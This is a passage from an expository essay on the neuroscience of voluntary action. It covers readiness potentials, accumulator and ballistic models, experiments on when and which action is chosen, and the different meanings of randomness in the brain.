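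In 2024, Jake Gavenas, Uri Maoz and Aaron Schurger investigated the source of these fluctuations by simulating a network of neurons that communicate through spikes. Medical Xpress, in *New study reveals the signals in your brain that initiate spontaneous actions* (2024), says the work demonstrates how spontaneous action can arise without input from the environment. The simulated neurons form competing clusters, and when one cluster becomes more active, it tends to suppress the others. With only fast connections, these periods of heightened activity would end almost at once, but the network also has slow-acting synapses that prolong them, so activity rises and falls over seconds. Both single neurons and the whole population began to ramp up about two seconds before crossing a threshold, without a triggering signal from outside the network.

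If ramps arise from clusters, neurons that ramp together should tend to fire together before the ramp begins. The researchers found this pattern in recordings from single neurons in the human medial frontal cortex, a region near the midline that is active before voluntary movements. A network that deliberately prepared movements might have clusters too, so this result is stronger evidence that slow ramps come from clusters than that they are unplanned. *Spontaneous emergence of slow ramping prior to decision states* (Griffin, Schurger and Garagnani, 2025) also reports slow ramps in a different kind of network, modelled on areas of the frontal and temporal lobes.

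Slow fluctuations could also explain why crayfish show a build-up lasting one to two seconds before they start to walk, much like the one in people. Schurger and colleagues suggest that nervous systems in general fluctuate slowly, and that averaging backwards from a movement will recover those fluctuations in almost any animal.

### Rival explanations of the same curve

Kornhuber and Deecke thought that the RP was a sign of planning and preparation, and some later evidence supports them. In *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018) had people wait for a target in a perceptual task. In some blocks they could skip ahead whenever they liked, and in others they skipped when instructed. The EEG varied less from trial to trial before both kinds of skip, but the drop was larger before self-initiated ones, as if the brain were going through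 a consistent process each time. An accumulator model could reproduce this only if its noise shrank systematically before a movement, which looks a lot like preparation.

Practice also affects the activity before a movement, which is odd if the early RP is just noise. In *Mesoscale cortex-wide neural dynamics predict self-initiated actions in mice*, Mitelut and colleagues (2022) trained thirsty mice to pull a lever for water and could predict the pulls several seconds ahead from activity across the cortex. In some mice, this interval became shorter with experience. They also cite a human study in which the RP grew with learning. But practice could alter the push or the threshold in an accumulator, so these changes show that the process before a movement has some structure. They don't show that the brain commits early.

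A second late-decision account, slow-cortical-potential sampling, doesn't involve accumulation. Voltages over the motor cortex rise and fall slowly all the time, and in 2016 Schmidt and colleagues proposed that people are more likely to start a movement while the voltage is becoming more negative. If so, averaging the voltage before many movements would recover the negative-going part of these waves. *Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement*, a 2018 review, reports that people are indeed more likely to act when their motor regions are more excitable. In this account the slow wave only biases the timing of the decision, whereas in the accumulator account reaching the threshold is the decision.

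The linear ballistic accumulator is the most awkward alternative to the stochastic accumulator because it is so similar, yet places the decision at the start of the trial rather than the end. In both models, a quantity rises to a threshold. In the linear ballistic accumulator, chance enters only at the start of each trial, when a starting level and a speed are drawn at random. The quantity then rises in a straight line, so anyone who knew those two numbers could calculate when the movement would come.

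Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes (2023), in *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements*, found that this model reproduces the spread of waiting times and fits the RP well. The model also predicts the result with the click, since a quantity that happens to be higher when the click comes will reach the threshold sooner. An early-decision model and a late-decision model therefore account for the same curves. Nobody had measured the supposed fluctuations on individual trials and traced them to a movement, though such evidence could favor one model over the other.

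Bogler and colleagues also object to how people describe the stochastic accumulator. *What Is the Readiness Potential?* (Schurger, Hu and colleagues, 2021), for instance, calls the spontaneous case a decision process "driven by noise in the absence of evidence/reasons". But in simulations with the 2012 values, the constant push had contributed about 0.7 by the time of the crossing, and the noise 0 on average. Bogler and colleagues compare the push to a strong person leaning on a door that will not quite open, and the noise to a weak person who rattles it. Slightly more than half the simulated movements happened within five seconds, while the push was still raising *x*, so *x* need not settle near the threshold before a lucky fluctuation carries it across. In the 2018 version the noise is not necessary, because with *I* = 0.1 and *k* = 0.6 the resting level (0.167) is above the threshold (0.1256),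 and the push alone would carry *x* across in about 2.3 seconds.

This correction is fair, but it matters less for the chance claim than it might seem. Noise with a mean of zero adds nothing on average, and the totals of what raised *x* don't explain why it crossed the threshold after six seconds on one trial and fifteen on another. Bogler and colleagues agree that in the accumulator all of that difference comes from the noise. The ballistic model's two starting numbers are also random. If that model were right, chance would still affect when a person moved, but the moment would be settled seconds before she reported any intention, which would support the order claim.

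Some recordings from animals suggest that the timing of a movement takes shape early. Bogler and colleagues discuss an experiment by Murakami and colleagues (2014), in which rats could wait for a large water reward or give up and take a small one. Some neurons in the rats' motor cortex carried information about how long a rat would wait, mostly around the start of the trial or before it, when an accumulator fed by moment-to-moment noise would have accumulated little. *Ramp-to-threshold dynamics in a hindbrain population controls the timing of spontaneous saccades* cites other animal studies in which neurons ramped more slowly before later movements, as the ballistic model predicts.

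*A brain-wide, trial- and time-dependent deterministic drive for self-initiated action decisions*, a preprint from October 2025, reports recordings of single neurons in eight brain areas of mice that were deciding for themselves when to act. Activity in any of the eight areas could be used to predict the time of the action up to several seconds ahead. The preprint attributes this to a deterministic drive that starts at a different level and grows at a different rate on each trial, and that accelerates as the trial goes on. Noise made the timing more variable, but the drive was enough to trigger an action without it. This is probably the strongest evidence against noise as the main trigger, because it comes from individual neurons and not from scalp averages. However, the study was in mice, and "deterministic" here describes how the drive develops within a trial. That leaves open what sets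 the drive's starting level and rate, and whether any of the noise in these models is random in the physicist's sense.

Another possibility is that the brain does accumulate something before a voluntary choice, but the RP doesn't reflect it. *Tracing the neural trajectories of evidence accumulation and motor preparation processes*, another preprint from October 2025, found signs of gradual accumulation in a different EEG signal, both when people chose freely and when they had no choice. The RP behaved more like a gate that opens just before a particular hand moves.

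### A ramp before every movement is not a forecast

The models differ on how much an RP reveals about what a person is going to do. Averages can't settle this because they include only the cases in which the person moved. Jeay-Bizot and colleagues compare the problem to dieting. Dieters have usually been gaining weight, but plenty of people gain weight without starting a diet, and you can't tell from the gain when the dieters decided to start.

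Some invented numbers show how large the gap can be. Suppose an experimenter divides a long recording into 1,000 short windows, and a movement follows 10% of them. Ramps appear in 95% of the windows followed by a movement and 40% of the others.

| | Ramp | No ramp | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement follows | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| No movement follows | 360 | 540 | 900 |
| Total | 455 | 545 | 1,000 |

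Almost every movement has a ramp before it, but a movement follows only 95 of the 455 ramps, or 21%. A ramp doubles the chance of a movement from its usual 10%, but someone who predicted a movement after every ramp would still be wrong about four times in five. Schurger and colleagues suggest that such false alarms explain why engineers have had limited success in using the RP to control devices by intention alone.

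To find out how often ramps are not followed by a movement, researchers need recordings from times when a person was in much the same situation and did not move.

### A slideshow with and without a button press

In *The time course of neural activity predictive of self-initiated movement*, Jeay-Bizot and colleagues (2026) obtained such recordings with a slideshow of nature photographs. Before each picture, the word "manual" or "automatic" appeared for a second. On manual trials, participants looked at the picture for at least three seconds or so, without counting, and pressed a button with the right index finger when they wanted the next one. On automatic trials, they kept still and the computer changed the picture after a delay drawn at random from their recent viewing times on manual trials. The two kinds of trial therefore lasted about equally long, and both ended with a new picture.

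The main analysis covered 15 people, who each completed between 350 and 1,400 trials, half of them manual. As expected, a slow negative drift preceded the button presses. It began 1.13, 0.77 or 0.53 seconds before the press, depending on which of three standard methods the researchers used to find its start. A weaker build-up also appeared before automatic changes, perhaps because people were expecting a new picture.

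The researchers then trained a machine-learning program to tell manual from automatic trials using half-second windows of EEG, moving the window forward 20 ms at a time. They chose the program's settings using separate data from three people in Paris, to avoid tuning it to the results they wanted to explain. Its score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen manual trial as more like a movement than a randomly chosen automatic one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

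The score stayed near 0.5 for most of the wait, then rose steeply from about 0.1 seconds before the press and reached 0.87 just after it. The 0.1-second estimate comes from the strictest of three methods for finding the onset of the rise. The other two gave 0.34 and 0.44 seconds. Much of the early rise came from three participants whose trials the program could classify unusually early. Without them, the strictest estimate moved to 0.02 seconds before the press. A simpler program that used only the slope of the voltage did no better before the press, which is evidence against the idea that the slow drift itself signals a coming movement.

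Many earlier studies had reported predicting movements well in advance, and the researchers could reproduce that result by changing the control. They had the program compare each window with an earlier one from the same manual trials, 3 to 2.5 seconds before the press. The program then appeared to detect the coming movement one to two seconds sooner than it had with the automatic trials as the control. But it did the same with simulated noise that contained no signal. In any slowly changing data, moments far apart differ more than moments close together, so a program can learn to tell later windows from earlier ones without detecting anything about movement. Jeay-Bizot and colleagues make a related criticism of the mouse study by Mitelut and colleagues, which took its comparison data from trials that had all ended in a movement.

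Jeay-Bizot and colleagues conclude that the brain commits to moving late, and that the early drift is at most an inclination. They acknowledge several limits:

- An early commitment might exist in individual neurons without showing up in EEG.
- The two kinds of trial differed in more than the decision, because only on manual trials could people expect to feel their finger move.
- The presses were not purely spontaneous, since the pictures probably influenced when people pressed. Three more people did a version closer to Libet's, with no pictures, and gave similar results.

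The second and third differences should have made the trials easier to tell apart, so they cannot easily explain why the program failed.

The journal *eLife* published the preprint, so far unrevised, with its referees' reports. One referee called the results a strong confirmation of what earlier work had suggested less clearly, but pointed out that the experiment compares moving with not moving and so does not show when an *intention* forms. The other praised the control condition but had more serious doubts about the conclusion, because failing to find an early difference in 15 people does not show that there is none. The program's success around the press proves only that it can detect large signals, and an early signal would probably be small. The average score was slightly above 0.5 before the last tenth of a second, though not reliably so. This referee also suspected that the researchers'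 processing of the EEG left unnecessary noise in it.

The same referee noted that the score plotted at 0.1 seconds before the press uses data going back to 0.6 seconds, so earlier activity might have contributed to it. This worry seems less serious, because a window ending at 0.3 seconds contains more than half of the same data, and the program did little better than chance with that window. Most of the information behind the score at 0.1 seconds must therefore have come from the final 0.3 seconds before the press.

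The objection about small signals is harder to answer. If the RP is an average of *x* on its way to the threshold, then *x* should tend to be higher shortly before a press than during an automatic trial, and a clean recording should separate the two somewhat better than chance before the crossing. A complete absence of early information would therefore be a problem for Schurger's model as well as its rivals. The simulations in the preprint do not address this, because the researchers randomly labelled half of a set of identical simulated trials "automatic". The slight early rise in the score may be real, and it would fit the accumulator quite well. The experiment makes it hard to believe that the start of the RP usually marks a firm decision, but it does not show which late-decision account is right.

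### When a person moves, and what she does

Because Schurger and colleagues gave participants only one movement to make, their model has a single *x*. It can vary when a press occurs, but not which hand makes it. Even if noise explained every difference in waiting times, the claim about chance would hold only for the timing of an action the person had already agreed to perform.

Schurger and colleagues suggest how the idea might extend to choices. Someone who is a little hungry and a little thirsty, reading the newspaper with coffee and a muffin beside her, will eventually reach for one of them, and a fluctuation might determine which. Their experiments did not test this, but the perceptual model they started from has several accumulators, one for each option, which race and inhibit one another. In the dissertation *From intention to action*, Jeay-Bizot (2026) urges researchers to stop looking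 for ever earlier signals and to look for ones that predict which action a person will take.

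## How one action is selected from several

A newspaper reader with coffee and a muffin beside her has three decisions to make: whether to reach for either, when to do it, and which one to take. Researchers treat these as separate decisions because a person can face one with the others already fixed. Libet's students, for example, had agreed to flex a wrist and only had to decide when, while someone who vetoes a movement is deciding whether to make it.

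The unconscious-selection hypothesis concerns which of several possible actions a person takes. Once the questioner has asked the woman for a city, she will almost certainly answer within a second or two, and only her choice of "Osaka", "Lisbon" or "Nairobi" is uncertain. The relevant evidence therefore comes from people and animals choosing between at least two options.

### Several reaches at once

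Paul Cisek's affordance competition hypothesis holds that the brain decides what to do and plans the movement at the same time, whereas on an older view it decides first and then plans. An affordance is an action that the surroundings make possible, such as grasping a nearby cup. Cisek proposed that the brain starts to prepare several available actions in parallel, partly in the regions that will later control the movement. These half-prepared actions compete, and information about which is more useful strengthens some and weakens others until one wins. *Computational mechanism underlying switching of motor actions*, a 2025 human study, traces the idea of parallel preparation to the psychologist Karl Lashley, who argued in 1951 that skilled behaviour involves activating several potential actions at once.

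The best-known evidence comes from monkeys. In *Neural correlates of reaching decisions in dorsal premotor cortex* (2005), Cisek and John Kalaska recorded from neurons in a region just in front of the motor cortex that is active while an animal prepares to reach. Many of these neurons fire most before reaches in one preferred direction. When two possible targets appeared, 43% of the neurons with a preferred direction fired if either target lay near that direction. Together, the neurons carried two sustained signals, one for each reach. A later cue identified the correct target without indicating its location. The signal for that target then grew while the other faded. The activity also predicted the monkey's choice even when the choice was wrong.

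Cisek and Kalaska combined recordings from many trials, so their average could appear to show candidate actions competing even if the monkey guessed one target on each trial and planned only that reach, sometimes left and sometimes right. They checked for such guessing, but Dekleva, Kording and Miller (2018), in *Single reach plans in dorsal premotor cortex during a two-target task*, showed that the check can fail. They simulated monkeys that planned only one reach at a time but strongly favoured certain targets, and the check wrongly indicated that these monkeys were planning two reaches at once.

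Dekleva and colleagues avoided averaging by recording from more than a hundred neurons at once in each of two monkeys. They used trials with a single target to learn what the activity looked like when a monkey was planning a particular reach, and could identify the direction from this activity on 97% of trials in one monkey and 98% in the other. On trials with two opposite targets, they measured how closely the activity before any cue resembled both plans at once. In simulations of simultaneous planning, the resemblance passed a chosen cutoff 84% of the time for one monkey and 87% for the other. In the real recordings, it did so only 6% and 3% of the time, hardly more than with a single target.

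Each monkey seemed to form one plan early and stick to it. On about one trial in ten, no cue came and the monkey had to choose a target itself. Its choice usually matched its early plan. When a cue did come, more than 90% of the monkeys' mistakes were reaches to the target they had first planned for. An early plan does not count as a selection here, however, because the monkeys usually dropped it when the cue pointed to the other target. In another experiment, two monkeys sometimes switched from one reach to the other without a cue.

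The disagreement about parallel plans remains unresolved. Dekleva and colleagues acknowledge that their task was easy, since the monkeys had nothing to memorise and plenty of time, and that longer training might produce two plans at once. *Bounded rational decision-making models suggest capacity-limited concurrent motor planning*, from 2022, describes several other experiments that favour parallel plans. In one, monkeys did not know which of two rules applied, and neurons in their reach areas represented the movement each rule would require. In another, one part of the parietal cortex encoded both an eye movement and a reach, while a neighbouring part reflected only the action the monkey later selected.

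Evidence from people is more indirect. In the 2025 study, participants took longer to start a reach when they had to choose between two targets, but were better at stopping it, as they would be if rival actions weakened each other. But *Differential Recruitment of Parietal Cortex during Spatial and Non-spatial Reach Planning*, a 2017 study, suggests that the brain may hold the locations of two visible targets in parallel rather than two planned movements. So the brain probably represents several options at once in some form, but it is less clear whether it prepares several movements.

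None of this shows that the options form outside awareness. In Dekleva's task, both targets were visible for up to a second, and a person doing the task would have known that there were two places to reach. Monkeys cannot describe what they are aware of, and Dekleva and colleagues suspect that the monkeys' preferences came from conscious strategies. The experimenters also supplied the options, whereas a woman asked to name a city has to come up with Osaka and Lisbon herself. According to the formation claim, she does this unconsciously.

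### Left hand or right hand

Haggard and Eimer (1999) asked participants to press a key with either hand while watching Libet's clock. This choice allowed the researchers to use the lateralized readiness potential (LRP), the difference in activity between the two sides of the brain as one hand prepares to move. In *Conscious Intention and Brain Activity*, Haggard and Libet (2001) reasoned that once activity favours one hand, the brain must already have selected which movement to make.

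If a brain event causes awareness of an intention, the awareness should come earlier on trials where the event comes earlier. The LRP is too faint to measure on a single trial, so Haggard and Eimer sorted the trials by W time instead. They divided each person's trials into an early half and a late half, then averaged the brain activity in each.

| | Early W trials | Late W trials |
|---|---|---|
| Mean W time before the movement | 530 ms | 179 ms |
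| Start of the LRP before the movement | 906 ms | 713 ms |

When awareness came earlier, the LRP started earlier, but the RP as a whole started later. Haggard concluded that the RP could not cause conscious intention but that the LRP might. The LRP also began well before W in both halves of the trials, by 376 ms and 534 ms. This is perhaps the most direct support for the order claim as applied to *which* action a person selects, since the RP in Libet's experiment was not specific to one option.

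Any conclusion about whether the intention or the lateralized readiness potential (LRP) comes first still depends on people's clock-based reports of when they had the intention. Haggard notes that the intention could have come first if people reported it about 500 ms late, though he doubts that ordinary errors of judgement are that large. Trevena and Miller found that the LRP started after the reported intention.

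Treating the start of the LRP as a completed selection also raises a problem similar to the one with the start of the RP. Suppose two noisy accumulators, one for each hand, race to a threshold, and an experimenter sorts the trials by which hand won and averages backwards from the movement. The winner will be ahead, on average, some time before it reaches the threshold, because a hand that is behind at that point usually loses. The average would therefore lean towards one hand while either could still win, so a completed selection would have to be shown on individual trials.

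Jeay Bizot (2023) tested how early a person's choice of action can be predicted from EEG. In some trials participants followed an instruction, in others they decided in advance, and in others they decided spontaneously, at the last possible moment. Preparatory activity began a second or more before the spontaneous presses, but a machine-learning program could not predict the spontaneous choices better than chance until very close to the movement. A program using EEG can miss information that the brain contains, but the result fits a race between candidate actions that stays undecided until late better than it fits a selection made when the averaged activity begins to slope.

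### Ten seconds ahead

The most widely publicised evidence for early selection comes from brain scans. In 2008, Soon, Brass and colleagues reported in *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* that they could find the outcome of a choice in brain activity up to ten seconds before the person was aware of choosing. Participants lay in a functional MRI scanner, which tracks changes in blood oxygen that lag behind neural activity. They watched a stream of letters, pressed a left or right button whenever they felt the urge, and then reported which letter was on the screen when they decided.

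The researchers trained a program on some of the scans to distinguish brain activity that preceded left presses from activity that preceded right presses, then tested it on scans it had not seen. The program was right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, using patterns from as early as seven seconds before the reported decision. Allowing for the delay in the blood response, that activity occurred as early as ten seconds before the decision.

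Areas near the front of the brain and in the parietal cortex predicted which button a person would press. The Psychologist reports that a different area, the supplementary motor area, which is involved in preparing movements, predicted when the person would press it, up to five seconds ahead. This gives some reason to think that "which" and "when" depend on partly different processes, and that the RP, which probably comes largely from the supplementary motor area, is a poor place to look for signs of which action a person will choose.

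A prediction accuracy of 60% doesn't require an unconscious decision, because people who try to behave randomly tend to switch too often. If someone changes hands on 60% of trials, an experimenter without a brain scanner can predict her next press 60% of the time by naming the hand she didn't use last. In *How Predictable are "Spontaneous Decisions" and "Hidden Intentions"?*, Lages and Jaworska (2012) trained a simple program only on people's earlier responses. It predicted the next choice about as accurately as Soon's program had from brain activity.

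Earlier choices could affect the scans in two ways. Blood oxygen changes slowly, so some of the response to the last press might still be present when the next decision begins. The program would then be detecting the previous press and predicting the next one from the person's habit of switching hands. Alternatively, the previous choice might bias the brain towards the other hand. Members of Soon's group later reported that the early signals predicted the upcoming choice better than the previous one. This counts against a leftover response, which should match the previous choice best. The brain could still have been biased by past choices, since that bias would concern the next press.

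Bode (2017), in *Uncovering contextual biases in human decision making*, argues that context influences a choice most when the person has no information favoring one option. If someone has no idea which wardrobe door her rain jacket is behind, the door she tries first may depend on which is more noticeable or which she opened yesterday. On this account, early brain activity affects the odds of a choice but does not determine it. John-Dylan Haynes, who led the research, was cautious about what the scans showed. "But we do not know yet where the final decision is made," he and his colleagues said in a press release on Informationsdienst Wissenschaft, a German science news service. They added that they still had to find out whether a person could reverse a decision prepared in this way.

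### A cue at a random moment

Jesse Bengson and colleagues (2014) removed the need for people to report when they had decided. Volunteers kept their eyes on the centre of a screen while EEG recorded their brain activity. They were told to wait for a symbol, which appeared at unpredictable intervals, before deciding whether to attend to the left or the right. Afterwards they said which they had chosen. According to UC Davis' *Does 'free will' stem from brain noise?*, the pattern of activity in the second or so before the symbol predicted the likely outcome. The brain thus seems to be already biased towards one side when the instruction to decide appears.

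The computer controls when volunteers choose, which neatly separates the timing of the choice from the choice itself. Volunteers could not know when the symbol would come, but they knew that one was coming and what the options were, so someone could have thought "left next time" and waited. Bengson therefore goes too far in thinking the design also shows that "we know people aren't making the decision in advance". If volunteers followed the instructions, though, the activity before the symbol influenced a selection that they hadn't yet begun to make.

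Bengson calls this activity background noise and suggests that it "allows us to be freed from simple cause and effect". If anything, the experiment is evidence against this. An earlier brain state that predicts a choice may be its cause, and the better it predicts the choice, the smaller the role of chance at the moment of choosing. The brain's state when the symbol appeared may itself be random, but the experiment doesn't test that.

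### Choosing a colour before choosing a hand

In these experiments, selecting an option was the same, or nearly the same, as selecting a movement. *Tracing the neural trajectories of evidence accumulation and motor preparation processes* separates the two. Lauren Fong and colleagues (2026) showed 49 adults pictures of balloons and asked them to collect a colourful range for a party. On free-choice trials the balloon had two colours, and people picked one. On forced trials it had one colour, which they had to take. In both cases they pressed the same key with the right middle finger as soon as they had decided, and only then used the left or right hand to indicate the colour. Each person did 288 trials. Free choices took 1.10 seconds on average and forced ones 0.86 seconds.

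A positive voltage over the back of the head grows as people judge what they are seeing, and it also grew before both free and forced key presses. It climbed faster when the decision was quick and reached about the same level just before the press however long the decision took, as a quantity accumulating to a threshold would. A rhythm over the motor cortex showed a similar pattern. The paper's p value for the slope of this rhythm on free trials does not match its t statistic of 1.47, but a second analysis also found the relationship between slope and decision speed. None of the signals differed reliably between free and forced choices in the moments before the press.

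Whatever makes someone choose pink seems to build up in much the same way as the information that a balloon *is* pink, which suggests that a free choice is not a special kind of event in the brain. But the signals track when a person commits to a choice, not which colour she chooses. Fong and colleagues did not use them to predict the colour, so their results do not show whether her brain already favoured pink before she knew she would choose it. The choices were also not purely arbitrary. Many participants had favourite colours or a strategy for getting a good mix, so what accumulated may have included those reasons as well as noise.

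### Words and ideas

Naming a city is closer to experiments in which people produce words. Rafael Malach's laboratory ran one with 23 people in an fMRI scanner to test Moutard and colleagues' idea about spontaneous fluctuations.

After resting for eight minutes, participants silently thought of words in a category, such as tools or words beginning with a certain letter, and pressed a button each time one came to mind. In other tasks they thought of unusual uses for everyday objects, or of things that were, for example, loud or round. In the control condition they repeated a given word, such as "rest", each time they heard a sound, and the sounds were timed to match the intervals between each person's own words. Participants came up with about 21 words in each two-and-a-half-minute block of the category task. The researchers analysed only words that came at least 12 seconds after the previous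 one, so that the activity from one word would not overlap with that from the next.

Activity rose about two seconds earlier before words and ideas that people came up with themselves than before repeated words. The variation between trials showed that this slow build-up was not just an average of sudden jumps. In a language area on the left side of the brain, people whose activity fluctuated more strongly at slow frequencies during the eight minutes of rest also showed more of those frequencies in their build-ups. This link did not appear for the repeated words, so general differences between people's blood responses are unlikely to explain it.

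This is reasonable evidence that slow fluctuations are involved in producing a word, but it isn't evidence about how the brain selects one word from several. The researchers suggest that the fluctuations activate different networks at random, and that a word comes to mind when the activity of one network crosses a threshold. However, their measurements don't distinguish between networks for different words, so they don't show that "hammer" and "saw" were both partly active before "hammer" came to mind. The correlation with rest is also a comparison between people, so it can't show that a fluctuation on a particular trial produced a particular word.

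So for the kind of choice in the Osaka example, the formation claim is still mostly conjecture. It is plausible, because some process must produce the name and people are rarely aware of searching through every city they know. But it is possible that only one name ever becomes a serious candidate.

### Donations that count and donations that don't

All the choices so far were trivial. *Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues, 2019) compared trivial choices with choices people care about, using the same screen and movements for both. The participants, who were active in their communities, rated 50 real charities, some of them on opposite sides of disputes about guns or abortion. They then saw the charities in pairs and pressed a left or right key.

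In the deliberate blocks, participants chose which of two charities should get $1,000. In the arbitrary blocks, both charities would get $500 whichever button the participant pressed. The researchers used a lottery to determine which donations they would actually make. Half the pairs were easy, with ratings at least four points apart on a seven-point scale, and half were hard, with ratings one point apart. The analysis covered 18 people, who each did 360 trials.

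| | Deliberate, easy | Deliberate, hard | Arbitrary, easy | Arbitrary, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time to respond | 2.13 s | 2.52 s | 0.98 s | 1.00 s |
| Chose the higher-rated charity | 99% | 83% | 54% | 49% |

People clearly weighed the charities when making deliberate choices and largely ignored them when making arbitrary ones. A normal RP preceded the arbitrary choices, but in the last half-second before the deliberate ones, the EEG voltage did not differ reliably from zero. Fourteen of the 18 people showed a significant downward slope before arbitrary choices, but only five did before deliberate ones. The LRP was about the same in both conditions, as expected, because the finger movements were the same.

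Maoz and colleagues think it most plausible that deliberate decisions have no RP at all, but it seems safer to say that the RP is much smaller. Their first test for the absence of an RP was inconclusive. The Bayes factors were 0.47 for hard choices and 0.97 for easy ones, and only values well below 1 favour no RP. Other analyses gave clearer evidence, but five people showed a slope, which is hard to dismiss altogether. Either way, the result undermines the assumption that an RP is a necessary step towards any voluntary act. Libet's hope of extending his findings beyond simple movements depends on that assumption.

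#### A race between values and a race between noises

To explain the difference, the researchers extended the stochastic accumulator to model which key a person presses as well as when. Each option has its own accumulator, and the first to reach the threshold wins. The model has two of these races. The first determines arbitrary choices. It takes place in the supplementary motor area, close to the electrode that records the RP, and noise dominates it. The second determines deliberate choices and takes place in an unspecified "Region X", where the values of the charities drive the accumulators. During a deliberate choice, the noise race continues without a threshold, so its level is random when the person moves, and averaging the signal backwards from the movement shows only a faint slope.

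The fitted numbers show how much chance contributes in each case. As in the single accumulator, an option's resting level is its push divided by its leak, *I*/*k*, and the threshold is 0.3.

For easy deliberate choices, the better-liked charity has a resting level of 0.23/0.52, or about 0.44, and the other has 0.06/0.52, or about 0.12. The noise around those levels has a standard deviation of only about 0.08. Without noise, the better-liked charity would reach the threshold in about 2.2 seconds, close to the 2.13 seconds people took. The other charity almost never reaches it first.

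For easy arbitrary choices, the resting levels of the two options are about 0.45 and 0.40, and the standard deviation of the noise is about 0.21, four times the gap between those levels. Without noise, both options would still cross the threshold, after about 2.0 and 2.7 seconds. People responded in about one second, so in the model noise makes the crossing happen sooner and largely determines which option crosses first.

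Hard deliberate choices fall in between. The favourite's resting level is about 0.34, the rival's is about 0.17, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.11, so the rival wins fairly often. In the model, chance plays a substantial part in some choices that people care about when the options are close, so decisions don't divide neatly into random and reasoned ones.

#### Other ways to read the result

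Deliberate choices took more than twice as long as arbitrary ones, and this extra time, rather than the choices' importance, might have caused the difference in the RP. The researchers therefore compared each person's faster deliberate trials with their slower arbitrary ones. The average times were then within about 0.2 seconds of each other, but the difference in the RP remained. Eye movements and the filtering of the EEG did not explain it either.

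Another suggestion is that the charities' names acted as simple cues. Someone who sees her favourite on the right may just press right, without making a decision that an RP could precede. Maoz and colleagues answer that people took longer over hard pairs and were less consistent about them, which a simple cue would not explain. They also doubt that the RP in arbitrary trials reflects extra effort to break a tie, because people made those choices faster.

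The RP may still depend more on when a person acts than on which action she chooses. In a deliberate trial, finishing the comparison gives her a reason to press at that moment. In an arbitrary trial she has no such cue, so she has to start the movement herself, much as Libet's students did. The difference in the RP might then come from how the timing was generated, and would be weak evidence about how the brain selects between two charities. The donation experiment can't rule this out because importance and timing changed together.

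Other findings conflict with the main result. Fong and colleagues cite studies in which the RP was larger before deliberate actions than before arbitrary ones. They also describe a model called COINTOB ("conditional intention and integration to bound"), which explains both kinds of choice with a single mechanism. An accumulator takes in mostly noise when there is no reason to prefer an option, and mostly preferences, goals and outside information when there is. The two kinds of choice would therefore differ in what goes into the accumulator, not in where the accumulation takes place. The disagreement affects how the RP should be interpreted more than it affects the hypothesis, since in both models noise determines the choice when reasons are roughly equal and matters less as they become more unequal.

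The experiment does not settle whether unconscious brain activity comes before the conscious decision in deliberate choices. Maoz and colleagues did not ask people when they became aware of their decisions, partly because they distrust the clock used to time awareness. They also say they have no positive evidence that consciousness plays a larger part in deliberate decisions. Some brain activity must precede a decision about a donation, and it might be just as unconscious as the activity before a flick of the wrist.

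### What a 60% prediction can mean

Predictions made before a choice are weak in most of the human experiments. Suppose an experimenter uses brain activity to predict 100 choices between left and right several seconds in advance, and gets 60 right. Specifying a choice between two equally likely options takes one bit of information, and a prediction that is right 60% of the time supplies only about 0.03 of a bit. Several quite different processes could produce the same score.

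| What the brain is doing | Why the experimenter gets 60 right |
|---|---|
| Early activity creates a bias, and chance does the rest | The activity only ever makes one option 60% likely |
| It selects early on some trials | She reads the 20 early selections perfectly and guesses the other 80, getting 40 of them right |
| It selects early on every trial | The scanner gives a blurred picture, so she misreads 40 |
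| It is still deliberating | She reads each early leaning perfectly, but later thoughts reverse 40 of them |

These possibilities have different consequences for the hypothesis. If the brain selects early on every trial, the order claim is true and the choice was settled long before the person knew about it. If early activity only creates a bias, chance may determine the outcome, but perhaps not until the last moment, when she might already be aware of choosing. If she is still deliberating, neither claim is true, because she has an inclination, thinks about it and changes her mind for a reason. People can do this even with trivial choices. One of Fong's participants might lean towards blue and then remember that she already has plenty of blue balloons.

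The same ambiguity affects choices that go against a person's stated preferences. In the hard deliberate trials, people picked the lower-rated charity 17% of the time. Maoz's model attributes this to noise. But a rating of five rather than four is a rough measure of how much someone values a charity, and seeing two charities side by side might make a person think of something they hadn't considered when rating them separately. A researcher who knew only the ratings would find the choice unpredictable in either case. Palmer's example of the woman offered a job overseas is ambiguous in the same way. Her leaning towards "yes" 40% of the time could reflect noise that will decide the matter, or it could mean that she hasn't finished thinking.

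Better recordings would narrow the possibilities. If poor recordings are what limits the predictions, accuracy should climb towards 100% as the recordings improve, even several seconds before the choice. If early activity is only a bias, accuracy should level off well below 100% except shortly before the choice. The monkey recordings hint at how this might work, because Dekleva and colleagues could read a plan on a single trial and watch the animal keep or abandon it. A levelling off would still not distinguish chance from later reasoning. To do that, an experimenter would have to detect a leaning as it formed, give the person a new reason to choose the other option, and see how late she could still respond to it.

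## What counts as physical chance in the brain

Suppose a person chooses left on some trials and right on others, although the trials look identical to the experimenter and she has ruled out any late change of mind. She would probably call the choice random. "Random" has at least four meanings, and the chance claim is much stronger under some of them than under others.

An outcome is *unpredictable* if an observer cannot forecast it better than the odds allow, given what she can find out beforehand. Eagle (2005) argues in *Randomness is Unpredictability* that randomness is a form of unpredictability. On that view, randomness depends partly on the observer, since someone with better instruments might predict the same outcome.

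A series of outcomes is *patternless* if each option turns up at a steady rate whatever came before. Kolmogorov complexity is a stricter mathematical measure, by which an object is random to the extent that it has no short description, as the philosopher Thomas Icard explains in Stanford Magazine. A chance process can still produce a pattern, since a fair coin gives ten heads in a row about once in a thousand sets of ten tosses. The digits of π involve no chance, and a short program can print as many of them as anyone wants, yet they pass the usual statistical tests for randomness.

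A *pseudo-random* series comes from a fixed rule and a starting number, but someone who doesn't know that number has no feasible way to tell it from a truly random series. Computers often use such series, and the Blums would accept one for their model machine.

An outcome is *undetermined* if the complete earlier state of the world and the laws of nature allow more than one outcome. Only this kind of randomness contradicts determinism, so libertarians about free will need it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* notes that people use "random" and "chancy" more or less interchangeably. That makes it easy to mistake evidence that an outcome was unpredictable for evidence that it was undetermined.

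### A choice that turns on one synapse

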